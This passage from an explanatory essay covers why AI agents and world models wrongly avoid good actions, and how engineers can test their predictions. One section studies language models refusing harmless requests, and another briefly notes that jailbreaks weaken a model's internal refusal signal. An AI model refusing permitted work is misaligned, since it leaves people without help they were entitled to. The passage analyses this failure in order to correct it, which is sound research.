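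However, correct predictions don't guarantee good choices. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models test actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to their goals. Because the simulated outcomes were correct, any bad choice made after a simulation came from how the agent used the prediction.

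Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate with the simulator than without it. GPT-4o fell from 40% to 36% and Llama-4-Maverick from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5 rose slightly, from 47% to 48%. Average performance dropped further on every task when the researchers forced the agents to simulate each action before taking it. The agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the causes, so the categories are less certain than the success rates, and newer agents may use a simulator better. But hesitation at a good action would not show that one of these agents' world models had predicted a bad result.

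### A model trained to warn

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), describes a world model that checks an agent's proposed action and generates a warning only if it predicts a problem. After reading what could go wrong, the agent can keep the action or choose another.

A model trained on failures could easily become pessimistic, so how the researchers labelled the data matters. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each training task. When some runs succeeded and others failed, a language model compared them, found the step where the failed run first went wrong, and wrote a warning for that step only. The other steps became examples of when to give no warning. This avoids blaming every action in a failed run for the failure.

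The labelling rules also allowed for exploration. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, an agent may enter a room, find that the object it needs isn't there, and leave. Under the rules for successful runs, the labeller was not to count this as a mistake, because the agent couldn't have known the object was missing without looking. Without that rule, the world model could have learned to warn agents against searching.

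After further training that rewarded completed tasks, the warnings raised the agent's success rate from 54.6% to 78.9% in ScienceWorld and from 72.7% to 80.4% on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a warning concerned an action that would have worked, so the agent may have avoided some good actions despite the overall gain.

The researchers also varied the number of silent examples per warning in the first stage of training. If this ratio affects the odds of a warning as stored failures affect the odds of a predicted fall, halving the number of silent examples per warning should double the odds of a warning. The columns marked "odds rule" show predictions calculated this way from the result for one silent example per warning.

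| Silent examples per warning | ScienceWorld: steps with a warning | Odds rule | Tasks completed | WebArena-Lite: steps with a warning | Odds rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 41.8% | 69.9% | 39.2% | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.75 | 32.8% | 32.4% | 70.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 26.4% | – | 72.3% | 24.1% | – | 72.5% |
| 1.5 | 19.8% | 19.3% | 72.1% | 26.7% | 17.5% | 72.5% |
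| 2 | 19.0% | 15.2% | 69.8% | 20.1% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| Original mix | 3.2% | – | 67.2% | 14.6% | – | 69.9% |

The rule fits well in the middle of the ScienceWorld range and at the top of the WebArena-Lite range, but it predicts too few warnings on WebArena-Lite when silent examples are common. Some mismatch is expected because a warning changes what the agent does next, and so changes which situations the model is given. Even so, models trained on the same recorded runs warned on anywhere from almost none to nearly half of all steps, depending on the mix of examples.

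More warnings did not always help. On WebArena-Lite, the agent's success rate was 72.3% with the model that warned most often, about the same as with no world model. False alarms could explain this, as could vague warnings that the agent ignored. Chance may also explain part of the differences between neighbouring rows, which are at most 2.7 points. Across repeated tests of the first-stage model, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in ScienceWorld and 1.8 on WebArena-Lite.

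Two features of the system limit the damage from a false alarm. First, the agent can ignore a warning. In a pilot version that passed on only warnings of trouble, it changed its action after 37% of them in ScienceWorld and 46% on WebArena-Lite. Second, the researchers deleted old warnings from the agent's history, so a false one could directly affect only the current decision.

Another pilot version predicted everything that would happen until the end of the task and gave this forecast to the agent at every step. On WebArena-Lite, the agent changed 24.6% of its actions, more than with any other kind of forecast tested, and its success rate fell from 72.7% to 71.1%, a drop within the variation between runs. The long forecasts may have been inaccurate and deterred the agent from some actions that would have worked, but the researchers did not execute the rejected actions to check.

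### Failures in the agent's own history

A language-model agent's prompt usually includes a record of its earlier attempts. A failure in that record can make the agent avoid an action without any change to the model's weights. The hot stove effect could therefore arise within a single conversation.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems, with the options and all earlier results described in the prompt. The models typically failed by dropping the best option after some early rounds and never choosing it again, like the robot that abandons the ramp after one early fall. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only in one setup, which asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each option's results instead of the raw history.

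Those models are now several generations old. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues looked for the cause of the problem in newer Gemma 2 models. They asked a model to work out which option an upper-confidence-bound rule would choose, then compared its reasoning with its action. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model still took the option with the best average so far in 58% of cases and the rule's choice in only 21%. Training with reinforcement learning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

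So a language model can give up a good option even when it has correctly concluded that the option deserves another try. Correcting its estimates would not help in those cases, because the error is in how it acts on them.

Early failures can also improve the choices of an agent that started out too confident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a task, and let them accept or decline tasks where failure was costly. Every model tested was overconfident, although most gave higher estimates to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

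When the prompt included their earlier failures, some models lowered their estimates and made significantly better decisions, while others hardly changed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so most of the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high.

Despite this result, failures in a prompt could still be harmful. Suppose a task earns 1 point for success and loses 1 for failure, so a model should accept it when the chance of success is above 50%. If a model's true chance is 40% but it believes 70%, a few failures can lower its estimate below 50% and help it avoid a likely loss. If the true chance is 60% and the model knows it, a few unlucky failures can make it decline a good task. It then gets no new results that could correct its estimate. The experiment mainly tested the first case, since every model in the study began overconfident.

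What an agent learns from failures during training depends on what it can do about them. The Qwen Team trained an agent on tool-use tasks in a simulator instructed to return errors, incomplete results and partly failed operations. The agent's score on MCPMark, a test of long tasks with real tools, rose from 21.5 to 33.8, compared with 24.6 after training in the simulator without those instructions, although the failures could have taught it to avoid unreliable tools. The simulator also specified the tools and the conditions for success, so an agent that kept going could still earn a reward.

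A second experiment by the same team shows that training can change how often an agent takes a particular action. One agent practised on a live search engine and another on a simulated one whose short search results left out part of the answer. The simulated engine made opening the full page worthwhile, and that agent went from 2.5 page openings per task to 4.0. The agent on the live engine often found enough in the short results and dropped to 1.5. It also scored lower on the test of broad web searches, 45.6% compared with 50.3%. It may have opened fewer pages because it expected to learn little from them or because it had lost the habit, and the number of page openings doesn't show which.

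### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because questions about killing people use the same word. A refusal looks like an avoided action, so over-refusal could come from a pessimistic forecast of harm.

The switching formula for the fork shows whether a refusal comes from a false prediction or a large penalty. Suppose answering a harmless request earns 1 point, answering a harmful one loses 19, and refusing earns nothing. The model should refuse if the chance of harm is above 5%. If the true chance for a certain kind of question is 1% but the model estimates 10%, it refuses because of a false prediction. If it correctly estimates 1% but its designers set the loss at 199, the threshold falls to 0.5% and it refuses because of the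 penalty.

Many models learn to refuse without this calculation. Developers fine-tune them on example requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. The training error measures only how likely the model is to produce the example response, so the model doesn't have to predict what would happen after a helpful answer.

The mix of examples can then produce over-refusal directly. Suppose the training set contains 500 requests with the word "kill", 400 paired with refusals and 100 with helpful answers. A model that goes by the word alone learns to refuse with 80% probability. If it always gives the likelier response, it refuses every such request, even if 99% of those from users are harmless. Adding more than 300 helpful examples would reverse its choice, but it would then help with the harmful requests too. To treat harmful and harmless requests differently, it needs examples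 that share the word but differ in what the person wants, just as the robot models needed examples of different actions from the same starting point.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama models to follow instructions. The models became substantially safer when safety examples made up 3% of the training set, a few hundred in all. But too many safety examples made them refuse safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

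*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing contrasting examples, a dataset of 16,000 requests that seem harmful but are not, with responses that reason through the context before answering. Fine-tuning on these examples substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without a general loss of safety. The result shows that data can correct over-refusal, but not whether the examples corrected the model's judgement of the requests or weakened the link between certain words and a refusal.

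### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction in a model's internal activity that tracked whether a request was harmful, and another that tracked whether the model was about to refuse. A direction is a pattern that researchers can add or remove while the model runs.

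Adding the harmfulness pattern to a harmless request could make the model treat it as harmful. Adding the refusal pattern tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement that the request was harmless. So a model can refuse a request it represents internally as harmless, in which case there is no false judgement of harm to correct.

Conversely, some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on their internal harmfulness signal. The researchers proposed using this signal to detect harmful requests, partly to reduce over-refusal. It could reduce over-refusal only if the model represents at least some wrongly refused requests as harmless.

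These experiments do not rule out pessimism as a cause of over-refusal. The first intervention shows that a false judgement of harm can also contribute to it, and the two causes may be common in different models or for different requests. The harmfulness signal is also a judgement about the request, which differs slightly from a prediction of what would happen after an answer. A model might classify a question about poisons as harmful without predicting that the user would hurt anyone.

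Refusal rates alone therefore don't show why a model refuses. Two models could refuse the same 10% of harmless questions, one because it overestimates the chance of harm and the other because its training examples linked certain words to refusal. Asking the models why they refused isn't enough to tell these causes apart, because "this could be dangerous" may be part of the response they learned to copy.

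## Checking whether the model or the action is at fault

An engineer with access to the agent's internals can get better evidence than its refusals. Four checks help distinguish a false prediction from a sound reason to avoid the action. In order of increasing effort, the engineer can change the prediction to see whether the agent's choice changes, count the training cases behind the prediction, compare the prediction with real outcomes, and try the action a limited number of times.

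### Changing the prediction

The engineer replaces the model's prediction for the avoided action with the true figure and changes nothing else. If the robot at the fork then takes the ramp, the false prediction was keeping it away. If it still goes the long way, something else is enough to keep it off the ramp.

| Why the robot avoids the ramp | Ramp's score now | Score with the true 5% | Does the choice change? |
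|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts 20.8% falls | −0.4 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Planner subtracts 4 for uncertainty | 3.5 | 3.5 | No, until the engineer removes the markdown |
| Owner sets the penalty for a fall at 150 | 2 | 2 | No, until the owner lowers the penalty |
| Policy learned a habit | None | None | No, until the policy trains again |

A model can be wrong even if correcting it doesn't change the agent's choice. A robot with both the 20.8% prediction and the penalty of 150 values the ramp at −23.3. Correcting the prediction raises that value to 2, still below the long way's 4, so the robot still goes the long way.

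Usually nobody knows the true fall rate, so the engineer has to use a neutral one, such as the rate on similar ramps. Zero is a poor choice because even the robot with the harsh penalty takes a ramp that it expects to be perfectly safe, so the engineer would blame the model for a decision that the penalty explains. It also helps to calculate the fall rate at which the choice switches, which is 12% with the normal penalty and 3.75% with the harsh one. The later checks then only need to establish whether the true rate is above or below that threshold.

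If the policy was trained in imagination, the engineer also has to retrain it before checking whether the agent's behavior changes. For a language-model agent, editing the predicted result in the prompt may be enough.

### Counting the training cases

Next, the engineer sorts the recorded cases of the action by situation, outcome and behaviour policy. For the ramp, the engineer could count falls and safe arrivals separately for wet and dry days and for novice and expert drivers. If a cell is empty, the model's prediction there comes entirely from other cases. A nearly empty cell provides only weak evidence. For example, after six dry runs by experts without a fall, a true fall rate as high as 39% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level.

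Counting whole training videos can also miss a shortage of particular kinds of frames. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their video model followed a robot arm's movements well but often got its contact with objects wrong. They suggest that too few training frames show contact.

An engineer can't tell from the log alone what its owners deleted. The thinned-out ramp log holds 50 falls and 190 safe runs, and nothing in it looks wrong. But if the robot's battery records show 1,000 ramp trips, the engineer can work out that 760 safe runs are missing. The log therefore contains every fall but only one in five safe runs, so $k$, the over-representation of falls, is 5.

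Once $k$ is known, the correction is to divide the predicted odds by it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The prediction of 20.8% corresponds to odds of 5 to 19. Dividing the odds by 5 gives 1 to 19, a probability of 5%, and the ramp's value returns to 7.5. The engineer can make this correction without retraining the model.

A rough value of $k$ is enough here, since anything above 1.93 brings the prediction below 12%. But guessing $k$ is still risky. If the log were complete and 20.8% of ramp runs really ended in a fall, an engineer who assumed a $k$ of 5 would send the robot down a bad ramp and lose 4.4 points a trip. Over-sampling may also distort a flexible network's predictions unevenly, in which case recalibrating the network on a fresh sample with the natural mix of outcomes is safer than using the formula.

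The correction does not fix confounding. The log from rainy days contains falls at their natural rate for those days, so $k$ is 1 and the prediction stays at 18.2%, even though the robot would fall on only 5.6% of runs in its drier workplace. The correction also can't be used if the log contains no ramp runs, because there is no sampling ratio to calculate.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes, action by action

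The third check uses held-out cases, which the model did not see in training. Suppose 1,000 held-out trips include ten on the ramp. If the model is right about the long route and overstates the ramp's fall rate by 15.8 percentage points, its average error over all trips is only 0.16 points. The more consistently an agent avoids an action, the less that action's error adds to the average. So the engineer has to compare the predictions with the outcomes separately for each action.

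Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, make a similar point about training in imagination, calling it a fallacy to assume that a model is equally accurate everywhere. Like NEUBAY, their method ends a simulation where its networks disagree too much, and on a set of simulated robots it learned faster and performed better than earlier methods of its type. But disagreement can't replace held-out outcomes, because it doesn't reveal a bias that all the networks learned from the log.

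The held-out cases need to come from a different source than the training data. If the engineer sets aside a tenth of the thinned-out log, about 20.8% of those runs will also end in a fall, so the prediction will look perfect. A week of complete records would expose the error if somebody used the ramp that week.

A model can be right on average about a single action and still be wrong in many individual cases. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two video world models on 240 runs by four robot policies in a simulator. People judged whether each video showed a success without knowing which model had produced it.

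| World model | Successes predicted as failures | Failures predicted as successes | Error in overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 13 of 96 | 26 of 144 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 11 of 96 | 12 of 144 | +0.4 points |

DreamTrue's predicted overall success rate was almost exactly right because 12 mistakes in one direction nearly cancelled 11 in the other. It wrongly predicted failure for 11.5% of successful runs, compared with 13.5% for Ctrl-World, a difference of two runs that could easily be chance. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DreamTrue's extra training, which penalised physically implausible videos. A developer who looked only at the bias in the overall rate would think the problem had almost gone, but an agent using either model would still reject roughly one good action in eight.

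A model can also get the overall success rate nearly right just because success is rare. If 8% of runs succeed, a model that always predicts failure underestimates the success rate by only 8 percentage points. It makes no optimistic errors, but it raises a false alarm on every run that succeeds.

For this reason, an evaluation should report calibration, ranking and false alarms. Suppose 10% of ramp runs end in a fall. A model that predicts 10% for every run is calibrated and raises no false alarms at the 12% threshold, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. A model that predicts 60% for the runs that will end in a fall and 30% for the others ranks them perfectly, but both predictions are above the threshold, so the robot would refuse every run. Xu and colleagues could see that the CureWM repair had a drawback because they tested for false alarms as well as optimism.

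### A bounded trial

If the records don't settle the matter, the engineer has to try the action. Suppose the ramp's true fall rate is either the 5% the engineer suspects or the 20.8% the model predicts. The robot makes $n$ runs, and the engineer accepts the ramp if at most $c$ of them end in a fall. With $X$ as the number of falls, the trial has to satisfy two conditions:

$$P(X > c \mid 5\%) \le \epsilon, \qquad P(X \le c \mid 20.8\%) \le \epsilon$$

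Here $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a good ramp or accepting a bad one. The binomial distribution gives the smallest number of trials that meets both conditions.

| Highest chance of each mistake ($\epsilon$) | Runs needed | Falls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 3 |
| 5% | 48 | 5 |
| 1% | 92 | 10 |

At the 5% level, the robot makes up to 48 runs and stops at the sixth fall. A good ramp causes 2.4 falls on average and fails the trial 3% of the time. A bad ramp passes 5% of the time and usually fails after about 29 runs. A robot that tests a bad ramp loses roughly 130 points compared with taking the long route. A robot that discovers a good ramp makes up that loss in fewer than 40 trips. The 26-run trial described earlier did less damage, but it passed a ramp with a 20% fall rate about one time in five.

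These figures assume that the runs are independent and that conditions match those in which the robot will work, so forty-eight runs on a dry ramp don't measure the fall rate on a wet one. The trial can reliably distinguish a fall rate of 5% from one of 20.8%, but not from every rate above 12%. A ramp with a fall rate of exactly 12% would pass 48% of the time, which is harmless because the two routes are worth the same at that rate.

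The engineer shouldn't simply add the new results to the old log. Combining the 240 biased runs with the 48 new ones would give a fall rate of about 18%, and the robot would keep avoiding a ramp that had just passed its trial. The engineer can correct for the over-represented falls in the old runs or leave those runs out.

### Estimating a policy's value from old data

When a trial is too dangerous, the engineer may have to judge a new policy from data that another policy collected. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, or offline policy evaluation when the data are fixed. A basic method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

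$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] G_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, and $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. Suppose the logged drivers chose the ramp with a probability of 1%, and ten of their 1,000 runs used it. For a policy that always takes the ramp, the formula gives those ten runs a weight of 100 and the other 990 a weight of zero, so the estimate is the average return of those ten runs. The estimate is 5 if one of them includes a fall, and 0 if two do. Even if the true fall rate is 5%, there is a 9% chance of two or more falls, which would make the ramp look worse than the long route.

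Longer tasks need much more data. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the logged drivers made the new policy's move half the time. Only about one run in 1,024 would match the policy throughout. If the drivers never took the ramp at all, every recorded trip gets a weight of zero and the formula returns 0. An engineer who read that as an estimate would conclude that the ramp is worse than the long route, even though the log has no information about the ramp.

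The weights correct for which actions the drivers chose, but not for which results the owners kept, so they give the ramp a value of −0.4 on the thinned-out log. If the engineer also counts each remaining safe run five times, the average becomes the correct 7.5.

An engineer can also test a new policy by running it inside a world model and recording how often it succeeds. This always produces a success rate, even where the model has no data, so the rate needs to be checked against real results.

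### Success inside the model and in the world

Quevedo and colleagues tested this approach with a video model whose training data included runs by OpenVLA, a robot policy, in the LIBERO simulator. They ran OpenVLA in both the simulator and the video model, using GPT-4o to judge whether each generated video showed a success. They then repeated the comparison with random noise added to the policy's actions.

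| Policy and tasks | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy on all four groups of tasks and overestimated the noisy versions at every level, although the margins of error are wide. The judge, GPT-4o, may have contributed to the low scores. It missed about 5% of successes in the simulator's own videos, which is too few to explain the gap, but it may miss more in generated ones.

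No single correction to the odds could fix these predictions. Cutting the odds of failure to a quarter would bring the predictions for the familiar policy much closer to the truth, but it would raise the predicted success rate for the least noisy version from 50% to 80%, when the true rate is 9%. An agent planning with this model would also make the opposite mistake from the robot at the fork, since it would undervalue familiar actions and favor unfamiliar ones.

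Underestimates also appeared in a comparison with real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to robot actions and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second generated videos. The model ranked the policies accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

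The model again gave success rates that were too low when the team tested the strongest policy with a different background, with small or large distracting objects, or with a new object for the robot to handle. It correctly predicted that replacing the handled object would hurt performance most. The team didn't break the underestimate down by individual action or isolate its cause. It did find that the model simulated contact with small objects poorly and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Faults like these could lead the model to predict failure for a run that would have succeeded.

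Other world models are too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies made more progress on three tasks inside both of the world models tested than on a real robot, though the comparison used only five real runs per policy and task. In Li and colleagues' test, Ctrl-World also overestimated success, most clearly where the policies rarely succeeded.

Most of these studies were designed to rank policies, and their main measures can miss a constant bias. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between predicted and real success as a key measure of a model used for evaluation. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations. But if three policies succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and the model predicts 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is 1. An engineer choosing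 among the three would still pick the best one, but an agent that could also stop for a guaranteed reward might reject them all because the predicted success rates are too low.

A model's rankings can also be wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two robot policies when they generated video in only two sampling steps. An engineer therefore has to check a model at the settings the agent will use.

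A world model can match a policy's overall success rate and still mispredict which conditions cause failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 60 pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes, selected because a small change in an object's position, angle or size had changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Of the 420 predicted changes, 400 were too small. For example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut one policy's actual success rate from 100% to 0%, but two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

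Zhang and colleagues see the small predicted changes as a risk of overconfidence, because they can make a policy look more robust than it is. The same error can also make predictions too pessimistic. A model that predicts 50% success at both angles overestimates success at the second and underestimates it at the first, where the robot always succeeds.

These comparisons score whole policies or scenes, while the engineer at the fork needs to know about one action. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. In its simplest form, the method adds the average difference between real and simulated results to the simulated average:

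$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i - f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the simulated result, $y_i$ is the real one, $N$ is the number of simulated runs, and $n$ is the number of paired runs, in which the robot faces the same situation in simulation and in reality. Suppose 10,000 simulated ramp runs give a fall rate of 20.8%. In 48 paired runs, the simulator predicts ten falls and the robot falls three times. The corrected estimate is about 6%, low enough for the robot to take the ramp. If the simulator also tends to predict falls in the runs where the robot does fall, this estimate is more precise than one from the 48 real runs alone. But the paired runs have to include the ramp, because pairs from the long route would correct only the prediction for that route.
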